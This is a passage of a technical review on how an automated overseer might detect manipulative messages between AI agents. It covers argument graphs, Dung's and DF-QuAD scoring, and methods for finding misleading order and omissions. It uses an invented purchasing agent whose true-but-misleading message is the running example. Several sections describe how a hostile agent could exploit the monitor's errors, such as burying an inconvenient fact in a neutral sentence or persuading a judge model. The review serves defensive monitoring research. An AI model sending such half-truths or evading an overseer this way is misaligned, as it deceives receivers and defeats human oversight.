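| Debate on every pair | 0.561 | 0.378 |
| Debate only when the first model is unsure | 0.585 | 0.427 |

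Debating every pair corrected 249 labels but introduced 236 errors, so it barely improved accuracy despite requiring considerable computation. Limiting the debate to the 14% of pairs on which the first model was less than 70% confident corrected 84 labels and introduced 48 errors. But the advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro alone is still tiny, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance.

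Attacks are hard to detect partly because they are rare. The trained model had only 160 to learn from. Only 42 of the 2,407 pairs were attacks, so a few different answers would noticeably change the attack score. The attack column is the most worrying one in the table for an overseer, which needs the attacks to find out what is wrong with a message.

### When people disagree too

Some of the measured errors may be on pairs that people would also label differently. In the study of European Parliament speeches, two human coders labelled each pair and agreed on 76.6% of them, and a third coder settled the disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 74% is therefore close to what one could expect of a person, and a much higher score might only mean that a model had learned the coders' habits.

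Pietroń and colleagues examined 442 cases in which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the annotators about sentences on abortion. They considered 46% of the cases borderline. When they relabelled all 442, they sided with the model in 87 but judged about 80% to be the model's mistakes. Disagreement between people therefore explains some of the mismatch between the model and the annotators, but not most of it.

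If two careful readers would draw different graphs of a message and an overseer blocks it, the sender can reasonably object to the overseer's graph. An overseer should therefore be cautious about blocking a message when the decision depends on one disputed link.

### Typical errors

Many errors come from judging a sentence by its wording instead of its role in the argument. Sentences with "but" or "although" caused the most trouble in the study by Pietroń and colleagues. In one, a speaker claims to support gun rights but says something must be done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The open model gpt-oss-120b gave too much weight to the first half and missed the call for regulation. A model could similarly misread "Supplier A is cheaper, but its quote leaves out shipping" as a reason to choose A.

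Models can make the opposite error with plain facts. One sentence reported a study in which students at schools without uniforms had higher self-esteem. This counts against uniforms, but gpt-oss-120b labelled it neutral. GPT-5.2 rarely made this mistake. Agents' messages are full of facts like "Supplier B delivered late", which the sender states without explaining how they bear on the conclusion.

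Models also seem biased towards assigning certain opinions to certain topics. When gpt-oss-120b misclassified a neutral sentence about the death penalty as an argument, it labelled the sentence as opposing the death penalty two-thirds of the time. Other errors arose when a model misidentified what "it" or "that" referred to and so gave the opposite of the right label. Decontextualisation should prevent many of these.

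Software can also mistake wording that expresses opposition for an attack when both statements are on the same side. In one of the debates that Alfano and colleagues constructed, a speaker called Arthur argues that a carbon tax raises costs for households and firms. He adds that his side rejects the proposal because of this burden at a time of high inflation. The second statement builds on the first, but Qwen2.5, a small 7-billion-parameter model, labelled it an attack on the first when prompted for an answer. The researchers attribute the error to "surface-level lexical cues".

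Their own method reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "attack", "support" and "unrelated" for each pair. It accepts a link only if

$$p_x - (p_y + p_z) > \vartheta$$

where $p_x$ is the probability of attack or support, $p_y$ and $p_z$ are those of the other two labels, and $\vartheta$ is a threshold. They set the threshold to zero, so a label needed a probability above one half.

| | Prompting | Using probabilities |
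|---|---|---|
| Attacks aimed at the same speaker's own arguments | 17.8% | 7.2% |
| Supports given to another speaker's arguments | 14.9% | 1.1% |

Alfano and colleagues treat lower figures as better, because debaters seldom attack their own arguments or support their opponents'. But they had no human labels to compare with, and the model knew who had made each argument. A program that ignored the arguments and labelled every pair "support" if they had the same speaker and "attack" if they didn't would score a perfect 0% on both measures. The probability method may have come closer to labelling pairs this way. That would work badly for agents' messages, because agents working together often support each other's claims, and an overseer would want to notice when an agent's message undermines itself.

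### Deliberately misleading text

No study appears to measure how well software finds support and attack relations in deliberately misleading text. The essays and political debates surely contain some misleading arguments, but their annotators did not label them as misleading. Pietroń and colleagues recommend that future tests include adversarial examples, which are texts designed to cause errors.

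Even high accuracy on ordinary text would not be enough to detect manipulation, because argument mining is meant to recover the argument a writer makes, whether or not it is a good one. A perfect program would record the lost customers and the lower quote as support for switching suppliers, because that is how the purchasing agent uses them. It would also miss the shipping cost, because the message never mentions it.

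A hostile sender could also exploit the software's known errors. It might disclose an inconvenient fact in a neutral sentence, far from the conclusion it undermines, and later claim to have been open about it. The results on distant links and plain facts suggest that some models would miss the connection, but nobody has tested this.

The nearest evidence comes from the debates about essay pairs, which changed 49 of the labels where the first model had been most confident. Of those changes, 62% were for the worse. Baba and Chudziak explain that the first model was usually right in these cases, and that one debater then misled the judge with a plausible argument for the wrong label. An overseer that uses a language model to link claims is therefore vulnerable to persuasion, much like the agents it is meant to protect, and can draw wrong links as a result.

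## Does computing over the argument graph lead to better verdicts?

Once an overseer has linked the claims, it can show the graph to a language model and ask for a verdict, or it can compute one with a fixed rule. A rule always gives the same verdict for the same graph, and urgency or flattery can't influence it. But it treats any wrong links in the graph as correct. In the experiments so far, some designs gave slightly better verdicts than a good model asked directly, and others gave much worse ones.

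### Accepting claims that survive attack

The best-known yes-or-no rules come from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung's framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The calculation does not use the content of the arguments.

A set of arguments defends a claim if it attacks every attacker of that claim. The most cautious of Dung's rules accepts a set called the grounded extension. To compute it, start with nothing, and in each round accept every claim that the previous round's claims defend:

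$$E_0 = \emptyset, \qquad E_{k+1} = \{a : E_k \text{ attacks every attacker of } a\}$$

Stop when a round adds nothing new. The result never contains two claims that attack each other.

Suppose, to continue the invented example, that the purchasing agent's advice has drawn a reply, and the reply has started an argument:

| Claim | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| P: We should switch to A today. | Nothing |
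| Q: A's quote leaves out shipping. | P |
| R: A's latest quote includes shipping. | Q |
| S: The latest quote has expired. | R |

Nothing attacks S, so the first round accepts it. S attacks R, the only attacker of Q, so the second round adds Q. The third round adds nothing, because Q attacks P and no accepted claim attacks Q. The grounded extension is therefore Q and S, and the overseer rejects the switch. Without S, the overseer would have accepted R and then P.

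The rule accepts any claim that nothing attacks. The purchasing agent's original message contains no attacks, so the rule would accept all of it, including the advice to switch.

If two claims attack only each other, neither is accepted. Dung uses the example of Richard Nixon, who was a Republican and so presumably not a pacifist, but also a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist. With only these two arguments, the grounded extension is empty. A hostile agent could therefore keep a true warning from being accepted just by denying it. But the denial wouldn't get the advice accepted, because the warning still attacks the advice and hasn't been defeated.

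Dung's graph has no support relations, so it can't show which conclusions lose their basis when someone withdraws a premise. In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) add a record of what each claim depends on. A language model translates each utterance into operations such as "observe", "undermine" and "revise", and ordinary code updates the record. In one scenario they wrote, a team chooses a software design based on three assumptions. When one assumption changes, the program is meant to flag that decision but not an unrelated one about access rights.

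They also tested five models on long streams of facts, of which 35% to 40% were later replaced. Accuracy on simple questions about the current facts ranged from 0.46 to 0.95 when the models searched the stream, and from 0.94 to 0.98 when they used the maintained record. The test supplied the updates in structured form, but the method also beat search when GPT-4o had to extract them from raw text. The method would suit an overseer that keeps one graph across many messages. But a conclusion passes if the claims it rests on still stand in the record, even if they are false.

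### Giving each claim a strength

Graded methods give each claim a number between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. A common one is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Each claim has a starting score $v_0$. If its attackers have strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$, their combined strength is

$$v_a = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - v_i)$$

The same formula gives the combined strength of its supporters, $v_s$. Either value is 0 if there are none. The claim's final strength is then

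$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \ge v_s \\ v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a \end{cases}$$

The calculation starts with the claims that have no supporters or attackers and works towards the conclusion.

Suppose "We should switch to A" starts at 0.5. "A quotes 4% less" supports it with strength 0.6, and "the quote leaves out shipping" attacks it with strength 0.8. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the conclusion falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.40. If the overseer accepts conclusions above 0.5, it rejects this one. Small errors in the graph reverse that verdict:

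| Graph | Combined support | Combined attack | Strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Attack missed | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Attack labelled as support | 0.92 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Quote counted twice | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Mislabelling the attack does more harm than missing it, and current software makes both errors. The last row shows why the overseer has to remove duplicates. A sender can change the verdict by stating the same reason in two different ways.

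Errors can also come from the strengths, which a language model estimates in most of these systems. If it had given the shipping claim 0.55 instead of 0.8, the conclusion would have come out at 0.525, even with every link correct.

### Who supplies the missing objection?

The purchasing agent's message never mentions shipping, so even a perfect graph of it would give the conclusion a strength of at least 0.80. Another agent or the overseer has to supply the attacking claim.

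*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write the argument graph. The method, ArgLLM, prompts the model for one argument for a claim and one against, though the model may omit either if it finds no convincing one. The model then scores each argument, and the DF-QuAD algorithm uses the scores to compute the strength of the claim. A deeper version also generates an argument for and against each of those two arguments.

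The researchers compared ArgLLM with asking the same model directly whether a claim was true. They tested seven models on general and medical claims, plus GPT-4o on the medical ones, for 22 combinations of model and dataset. With one argument on each side and a starting score of 0.5, ArgLLM was less accurate in 21 of them. When the starting score was the model's own confidence in the claim, ArgLLM was more accurate in 8, equal in 4 and less accurate in 10. GPT-4o judged 85% of the medical claims correctly when asked directly, 83% with ArgLLM starting from its own confidence, and 74% with ArgLLM starting from 0.5. The model's first opinion evidently contributed more to accuracy than the arguments it wrote afterwards.

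ArgLLM's main advantage is that people can dispute its verdicts in detail. In one example, a reader noticed a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict from false to true, the correct answer. Freedman and colleagues also prove that adding an attacker to a conclusion can never raise its DF-QuAD strength. A sender whose message is blocked can point to the score or link it disputes, and the overseer can recompute the result.

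A model might well generate the objection that the quote may not include shipping, since quotes often don't. But it can't verify this without access to the quote, so an objection written this way still needs checking against evidence.

### Predicting who won a debate

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) reports a broader comparison on 2,186 true-or-false questions about debates and discussions. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash directly gave 74.38% accuracy, while ArgLLM scored 65.69% with one layer of arguments and 64.64% with two. The paper's own design, Qnt-Arg, reached 78.41%.

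In Qnt-Arg, a language model writes arguments from the point of view of each real speaker in the debate, based on what that speaker said, instead of inventing a case for each side. The model scores each argument and, separately, how well the argument bears on its target. DF-QuAD then uses the product of the two scores. The conclusion starts at the probability given by Perplexity Decider, rather than at 0.5. Perplexity Decider is a decision model that returns scores for fixed answers instead of writing text.

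| Dataset | What the method had to predict | DeepSeek asked directly | Decision model asked directly | ArgLLM | Qnt-Arg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMV | Whether a reply changed the poster's view | 68.5% | 70.3% | 61.2% | 70.9% |
| DebateArt | Which side won | 70.2% | 77.7% | 63.8% | 76.6% |
| CEDAR | Which side won | 58.3% | 66.5% | 51.7% | 67.9% |
| IQ2 | Which side gained more audience support | 59.1% | 60.0% | 48.6% | 60.0% |
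| Supreme Court | Whether the petitioner won | 77.0% | 76.6% | 65.2% | 81.0% |
| Wikipedia | What happened to an article proposed for deletion | 97.4% | 97.8% | 83.6% | 97.8% |
| All | | 74.4% | 77.0% | 64.6% | 78.4% |

The four-point gain over asking DeepSeek directly overstates the graph's value, because Qnt-Arg also uses a second model. The decision model alone scored 76.99%, so adding the graph gained 1.42 points, or about 31 more correct answers. When DeepSeek supplied the starting score, Qnt-Arg reached 75.30%, less than a point above asking DeepSeek directly. Taking the most common of five DeepSeek answers, without a graph, gave 76.44%.

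Han and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the design removed. Accuracy fell to 74.75% when the conclusion started at 0.5, to 76.72% when each argument and its link shared one combined score, and to 72.37% with both changes. The version with both changes scored almost eight points higher than ArgLLM, which works much the same way but doesn't take its arguments from the real speakers. This suggests that an overseer should build the graph from what the agents said before asking a model to invent objections.

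The best evidence that the calculation itself helps comes from a test in which a language model read the finished graph, with all its scores, and gave its own verdict. The model was right 75.07% of the time, compared with 78.41% for DF-QuAD on the same arguments. When the model read only the text of the arguments, it was right 73.92% of the time.

The calculation helped most when the decision model was unsure. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, the calculation corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. In one uncertain case, about drugs in sport, the decision model gave the winning side a 38.5% chance of having won. The calculation raised this to 52.6%, which made the verdict correct. Without two rebuttals to the other side's arguments, the figure would have been 49.2%. An overseer could therefore run the calculation only on messages where its first judgement is close.

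The datasets also limit what these scores show about detecting manipulation, because in several of them the answer counted as correct is whichever side won over an audience or a reader. A method gets credit for predicting a win even if the speaker won with a misleading argument. The Supreme Court and Wikipedia datasets record decisions by judges and editors, who have to give reasons, but those decisions aren't tests of truth either. An overseer that learned to recognise winning arguments might let the most persuasive manipulation through.

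### Sorting conflicting evidence

Han and colleagues also tested claims against retrieved evidence, where a verdict is correct if it matches whether the claim is true. Their method for this, Qlt-Arg, applies Dung's rule with each piece of evidence as an argument. A model finds the pairs that contradict each other and scores the credibility of each piece. In each pair, the more credible piece attacks the less credible one. Because the attack runs only one way, this avoids the stalemate in the Nixon example. If the scores are equal, neither piece attacks the other, so the rule may accept both despite the contradiction. The final model reads all the evidence, with the credibility scores and a note of which pieces are in the grounded extension.

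One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the report's body said that vomiting had caused the tear. The body received a credibility score of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body attacked the headline. DeepSeek had answered yes when given the evidence alone, but with this information it correctly answered no.

The overall results are mixed. The table shows accuracy with ten pieces of evidence per claim. ArgRAG, an existing method, computes graded strengths from the evidence.

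| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reads the evidence | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Decision model reads the evidence | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Qlt-Arg on every claim | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Qlt-Arg only where the graph rejects evidence | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

The graph accepted every piece of evidence for 73% of the claims in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 93.5% in DeepFact-Bench. The researchers therefore tried using Qlt-Arg only when the graph rejected something, and otherwise had DeepSeek read the evidence normally. This beat DeepSeek alone by between 0.17 and 3.08 points on all three datasets, with either five or ten pieces of evidence.

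On CONFACT, the researchers also varied what the final model could see. It scored 80.33% with both the credibility scores and the list of accepted evidence, 78.52% with only the credibility scores, 76.72% with only the list, and 78.23% with neither. The list therefore lowered performance unless the model could also see the credibility scores behind it. An overseer that forwards only "accepted" and "rejected" labels to a receiver might lower the receiver's performance in the same way.

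### Letting trusted facts attack claims

Credibility scores are still a model's estimates. Cakar and Kristensson instead protect some claims from attack. A user writes a file of trusted facts, the software splits it into separate facts, and a classifier checks whether each one attacks any claim in the agents' text. The links run only from facts to claims, so no agent can attack a fact. Under Dung's rule, every fact is therefore accepted and any claim it attacks is rejected.

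If the file stated that A's quote leaves out shipping, that fact could attack the advice to switch, even though the message doesn't mention the omission. The software can also send the attacked claims back to the agents, with the facts and the reasoning that led to each claim, and ask for a revision.

The demonstration was easier than real use would be, because the researchers picked statements from a risk report written by AI agents and planted facts that contradicted them. The software found the planted contradictions, but nobody measured how many it would miss in ordinary use, or how often it would wrongly mark a true claim as attacked. The classifier found only 70% of the attacks in the short texts used to test it. A wrong link from a fact is also hard to undo, because no other claim can counter it.

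In a report where most claims support each other, an attack on one claim can affect conclusions many steps away, and Cakar and Kristensson suggest limiting how far the effect spreads. The user also has to know in advance which facts will matter. A company could list its approved suppliers and budget, but it might not think to list what each quote leaves out.

### Removing one link at a time

An overseer that computes a verdict can also find out which link the verdict depends on. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, do this by deleting one link, recomputing the conclusion and comparing the results. If $\sigma(m)$ is the strength of conclusion $m$, and $\sigma^{\ominus x}(m)$ is its strength without the link from claim $x$, the influence of $x$ is

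$$\Delta(x) = \sigma(m) - \sigma^{\ominus x}(m)$$

In the supplier example, the conclusion has a strength of 0.40. Deleting the link from the shipping claim raises the strength to 0.80, so the link's influence is −0.40. Deleting the link from the quote lowers the strength to 0.10, so that link's influence is +0.30. The shipping link has the most influence and is the only one whose removal reverses the verdict.

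This gives a reviewer a short list of links to check. If deleting a single link changes the verdict, a person can check that link before the overseer blocks the message. One spurious link can't have caused the verdict if no single deletion changes it. But the analysis can't reveal a claim that nobody has added to the graph. For the original message, it would only rank the reasons the sender chose to give.

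ARGORA builds its graphs from a discussion among several copies of a model and discards near-duplicate arguments, which limits double counting. With GPT-4o-mini on seven sets of questions, it beat the best simpler method on four, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. The simpler methods included majority votes among three separate answers. The largest gain was on questions about common misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 82.6% to 88.2%.

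ARGORA can also override its own verdict when a judge model that hasn't seen the graph reaches a different one, provided that deleting one link from the graph would make the two verdicts match. With DF-QuAD, overriding changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

Jin and colleagues also gave the system an invented report of a ransomware attack that contained four signs of fabrication. Three copies of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3 found all four, including the absence of any forensic evidence that files had been encrypted or stolen. One copy working alone found none and judged the report genuine, as did the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The missing evidence is the most relevant sign here because the agents had to notice an omission. But the test used only one report and doesn't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the graph.

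### Robust arguments and convincing ones

If structure is to protect agents from persuasion, a claim's score shouldn't depend on how persuasive it sounds. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, tested how far this holds. In their method, a language model scores how strongly each argument in a debate attacks each of the others. A formula then repeatedly updates every argument's strength until the values settle:

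$$\text{new strength} = \frac{1 + \beta \times \text{defence}}{1 + \alpha \times \text{attack}}$$

"Attack" is the sum of the attackers' current strengths, each multiplied by how strongly that argument attacks this one. "Defence" is a similar sum over the arguments that attack those attackers. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much attacks and defences count.

Six models used the method to rank the arguments in 300 machine-written debates. Their average agreement was 0.62, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. When the same models ranked the arguments directly, agreement was 0.31 to 0.34. An overseer's decisions would therefore depend less on which model it used. But the models could share a mistake, so higher agreement doesn't show that the rankings are more accurate.

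The researchers then compared the scores with human votes in 5,717 online debates. Voters found the side with the higher total score more convincing in 49.3% of cases, about the same as guessing. The correlation between the difference in scores and the margin of the vote was −0.009.

This independence is partly an advantage for detecting manipulation, because a score that rose with convincingness would favour the messages an overseer most needs to stop. Misra and colleagues suggest flagging arguments that people find convincing but that stand up poorly to the attacks on them. An overseer could similarly hold back a message that persuades a test agent but has a weak argument graph.

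But random scores would also be unrelated to convincingness. Sound arguments presumably persuade people at least some of the time, so a good measure of soundness might show a small positive correlation. The graphs in this test came from a small entailment model, not the stronger models used for the rankings, and simpler formulas applied to the same graphs also scored close to guessing, at about 51%. The result may therefore reflect poor graphs more than a real separation between soundness and appeal. The researchers did not test whether high-scoring arguments were true, and they warn against using the method by itself to make decisions.

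Like Dung's rule, the formula also favours claims that nobody attacks. In the machine-written debates, its rankings almost exactly matched the order of the arguments from least to most attacked. A half-truth would therefore rank near the top if no one had noticed what it left out.

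## How can a message mislead when every sentence in it is true?

Every factual sentence in the purchasing agent's message about Suppliers A and B is true, so an overseer that checks them one at a time will pass them all. The receiver will probably still draw two false conclusions: that the company lost two customers because Supplier B was late, and that Supplier A is cheaper. Methods that check facts separately barely detect messages like this. Methods that compare the receiver's likely conclusion with fuller evidence do considerably better, but they need that evidence and also flag some honest messages.

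### Lying, misleading and implying

Lying is usually defined as asserting something you believe to be false, but a speaker can also mislead by saying only true things and letting the listener draw a false conclusion. At a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court ruled that he had not committed perjury, because his answer was literally true.

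The philosopher Paul Grice's 1967 lectures explain why such an answer misleads. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which Grice described as following four maxims of giving enough information (quantity), saying only what there is good reason to believe (quality), staying relevant (relation), and being clear and orderly (manner). If the words alone seem to break a maxim, the listener looks for a further meaning that would satisfy it. A reply about the company is relevant to a question about Bronston only if he had no account of his own, so the lawyer infers that he had none. Grice called a meaning conveyed in this way an implicature.

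Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. Bronston could have added "and so did I", which would have been a contradiction if his answer had entailed that he had no account. A splitter that extracts only what a message entails therefore misses every implicature.

The supplier message invites at least two inferences that it doesn't state. The loss of two customers is relevant to choosing a supplier only if a supplier contributed to it, so the receiver infers that B's lateness drove them away. Shipping costs obviously affect the choice, so the receiver also assumes that the sender would have mentioned them if A's quote left them out.

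*Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender and a rational receiver. In this model, a false message deceives nobody if the receiver can predict the sender's bias and correct for it, but the same correction can make a true message deceptive when the bias is absent. Suppose an agent usually overstates costs by 10% but this time reports the true figure, $100. A receiver who makes the usual correction will believe the cost is about $91.

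In the model, raising the penalty for deception makes messages more informative but also more predictably biased, and raising the penalty for literal untruth has the opposite effect. If AI agents respond to penalties in the same way, an overseer that punishes only false sentences could make their messages less informative.

Every message leaves something out, so omission alone can't count as misleading. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, counts an omission as misleading only if it creates a false impression about something that matters. Its definition leaves out the sender's intention because a transcript doesn't reveal it. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact similarly rates a statement "half true" if it is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context, according to *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*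 (2025).

### Where the false impression comes from

A claim-by-claim check can miss at least five sources of a false impression. The first two examples below come from the supplier message, and the rest are variations on it.

| Source | What the message contains | What the receiver may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Order | B delivered late. We lost two customers. | The late delivery drove the customers away. |
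| Omitted fact | A quotes 4% less per unit. | A costs less overall. |
| Unstated premise | A is cheaper, so we should switch. | A can deliver as much as B does. |
| Mixed periods | B delivered late (last year). B raised its prices (this year). | B is now both late and expensive. |
| Emphasis | Three sentences on one late delivery, a few words on forty punctual ones. | B is usually late. |

These ways of misleading overlap. The order of the first two sentences misleads only because the message leaves out the dates. Long arguments with a hidden flaw are a different problem because at least one of their steps is wrong.

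Outright invention is less common than these subtler methods, at least among messages that professional fact-checkers examine. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, collected 2,216 such messages from 2019 to 2025, mostly from politicians and social media, and found the main way of misleading in 2,052 of them:

| Main way of misleading | Share |
|---|---|
| Conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | 24.8% |
| Exaggeration | 22.8% |
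| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% |
| Invention or alteration | 16.1% |
| Real material in the wrong context | 11.2% |
| Wrong source or speaker | 7.5% |

One post correctly reported how a measure of poverty had changed under Presidents Trump and Biden but said too little about the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures. Fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, so these shares don't show how often ordinary messages mislead. The shares may also be different for messages between agents.

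Emotional wording is a weak warning sign. Yi rated 58% of the misleading messages as highly emotional, compared with 13% of the others, but the statistical association was small. An agent can also write a half-truth in a flat tone, as the purchasing agent did.

### True events in a false order

MontageLie, a benchmark published in May 2025, tests whether software detects when true events are presented in a misleading order. It contains 1,303 source texts averaging about 4,200 words, about half from books and half from television scripts. Each comes with a correct summary of about 260 words and four false ones. A language model made the false summaries by rearranging the same events to suggest a different story. They range from heavily reordered ("easy") to slightly reordered ("extreme").

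Two people checked 200 of the false summaries. At every level, at least 98% kept the original events intact, and at least 96% changed the meaning. A method passes the test if it scores the correct summary above the false ones. The table shows AUC, where 50% is guessing:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini reads the whole summary | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
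| Qwen3-32B reads the whole summary | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| AlignScore checks each sentence | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| FActScore checks each atomic fact, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

FActScore, which splits text into atomic facts, did no better than guessing. The same model scored almost 14 percentage points higher when it read the whole summary. Splitting the summary into sentences worked slightly better than splitting it into atomic facts, perhaps because a sentence sometimes keeps two events and the link between them together.

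These models are old, and a current one would probably do better at reading the whole summary. But a stronger model wouldn't fix FActScore, because the correct summary and the false ones contain the same facts. A perfect fact-checker would give them all full marks and still score 50%.

The benchmark also includes honest retellings that change the narrative order, for example with flashbacks, but keep the meaning. The methods scored these much like the originals. This is encouraging for an overseer, because honest agents often report a result before the events that led to it.

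A list of separate facts leaves out more than their order. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that such a list can't express how facts are grouped either, and that adding a check on order still leaves it a list. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found a related weakness in one of its three sets of summaries. The more a claim's meaning depended on the rest of the document, the worse the automatic scores were at judging its accuracy.

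### Adding a check on order

The researchers who built MontageLie also proposed a repair, DoveScore. It splits a text into events, such as "B delivered late", and descriptions that don't depend on time, such as "B is based in Leeds". A language model checks each fact against the source. It then lists the correct events twice, once in the order of the source and once in the order of the text under test, and compares the two lists. The score is

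$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

where $S_E$ is the share of events that are correct, $S_D$ is the share of descriptions that are correct, and $\alpha$ is the share of all the facts that are events. $S_{EO}$ measures how well the two orders agree, from 0 to 1.

The supplier message has two events (the late delivery and the loss of the customers) and one description (A's lower quote). All three are correct, so a score that only counts true facts would be 1. But the customers left before the late delivery, so the message has its only pair of events in the wrong order and $S_{EO}$ is 0. The DoveScore is then

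$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 \approx 0.33$$

If the agent put the two events in the right order and still left out shipping, the score would rise to 1.

On MontageLie, DoveScore's average AUC was 65.25%, which means a reordered summary would score higher than the correct one in about a third of comparisons. That average was about 15 points better than FActScore's but only one point better than that of the same model reading the whole summary. On the slightly reordered summaries, DoveScore's AUC was 57.9%, marginally worse than when the model read the whole summary. The researchers say the step that sorts the events most needs improvement.

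Putting events in order may be easier for an overseer, who can often use the timestamps in a log, than for DoveScore, which has to work out the true order from a long story. If each claim also includes its date, ordinary code can report that the customers left on 3 March, before the delivery was late on 12 March.

Even when a message gives events in the right order, that order doesn't prove that one caused another. Customers who left after a late delivery may have left because of the price. When a message suggests a cause, the overseer has to check that suggestion as a separate claim.

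### True facts about different people

A text can also mislead by combining facts about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that models such as Llama-chat could write a paragraph in which every fact was verifiable but the whole was false, because the facts were about different people who shared a name. For example, if one John Smith designed bridges and another won a rowing medal, a biography that attributes both facts to the same John Smith describes a person who doesn't exist.

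A paragraph can mislead by combining true facts about two people with the same name as if they were one person. A checker that looks up each fact separately finds support for all of them. Chiang and Lee found that FActScore overestimated how factual such paragraphs were for this reason. Their corrected version, D-FActScore, accounts for ambiguous names and scored four widely used open models more than 10% lower than FActScore did.

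A checker could verify each claim correctly and still miss a mismatch between claims. Suppose a company buys from two firms called Meridian. If the splitter writes only "Meridian" in each claim, the checker may confirm a late delivery from one firm's records and a price rise from the other's, making it seem that one firm did both. The overseer can avoid this by putting a supplier number and a date in every claim, then checking whether claims that appear to share a subject are based on records about the same firm and period.

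### Finding what the message leaves out

The overseer can notice an omission only by comparing the message with a fuller account. Most research on detecting omissions uses news, where other articles about the same event often contain the missing fact.

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents OmiGraph, a system that compares a news item with similar articles from the preceding few days. It splits them all into segments and uses a language model to describe what the item omits from each related segment and the apparent purpose of the omission. A trained network combines these descriptions with an ordinary misinformation detector. When that detector was BERT, a small language model, OmiGraph raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.75 on English items and from 0.79 to 0.84 on Chinese ones.

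These scores cover all kinds of misinformation, including invented stories, so they don't show how many omissions the system found. Wang and colleagues also sorted the omissions by type in a sample of 500 articles from each language. Honest news often left things out too, especially the complexity of an issue. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and opposing views.

They also tried the system without other articles, and had a language model guess what the item might have left out. F1 on the English items was 0.73 to 0.74, so guessing preserved more than half of the improvement. But a model is unlikely to guess something as specific as the date two customers left.

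*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that states missing facts explicitly. It pairs each sentence with three similar articles from the preceding week. For each pair, a language model writes a short phrase giving a fact that is in the article but not in the sentence, or reports that nothing is missing. The system's F1 score reached 0.79 in English and 0.89 in Chinese, compared with OmiGraph's best published scores of 0.76 and 0.86.

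On the English items, F1 fell to 0.76 when the network no longer received the text of the missing facts, and to 0.74 when the system had no articles to compare with. These differences are small and may not be reliable, because the paper's English figures are inconsistent. F1 scores of 0.793 for real items and 0.780 for misinformation imply an accuracy of about 0.79, but the paper reports 0.81. Still, the English test items averaged only about one and a half sentences, close to the length of many agents' messages.

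### Comparing two readings of the same news

In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating omission. They studied news previews (the headline and picture people see on social media), which can be accurate and still give the wrong idea of the article. A language model wrote down what a reader would understand from the preview alone, then from the full article. They counted a preview as misleading if an omission substantially changed the apparent nature or implications of the event.

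The researchers kept only previews on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed, which gave them 6,000 examples, half of them misleading. People who reviewed the labels confirmed more than 94% of them. The researchers then tested open models on 1,000 of the examples, with the full article available:

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Honest previews passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% | 68% |
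| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with reasoning | 76% | 81% | 79% |
| OMGuard (Qwen3-VL-8B after training) | 88% | 84% | 86% |

OMGuard writes the two interpretations itself, then gives a verdict and a reason. Training made it as accurate overall as a model almost thirty times larger, and it caught more of the misleading previews. When the largest model reasoned at length first, it caught no more misleading previews and wrongly flagged about five times as many honest ones. The researchers attribute the extra false alarms to reasoning models treating harmless differences as suspicious.

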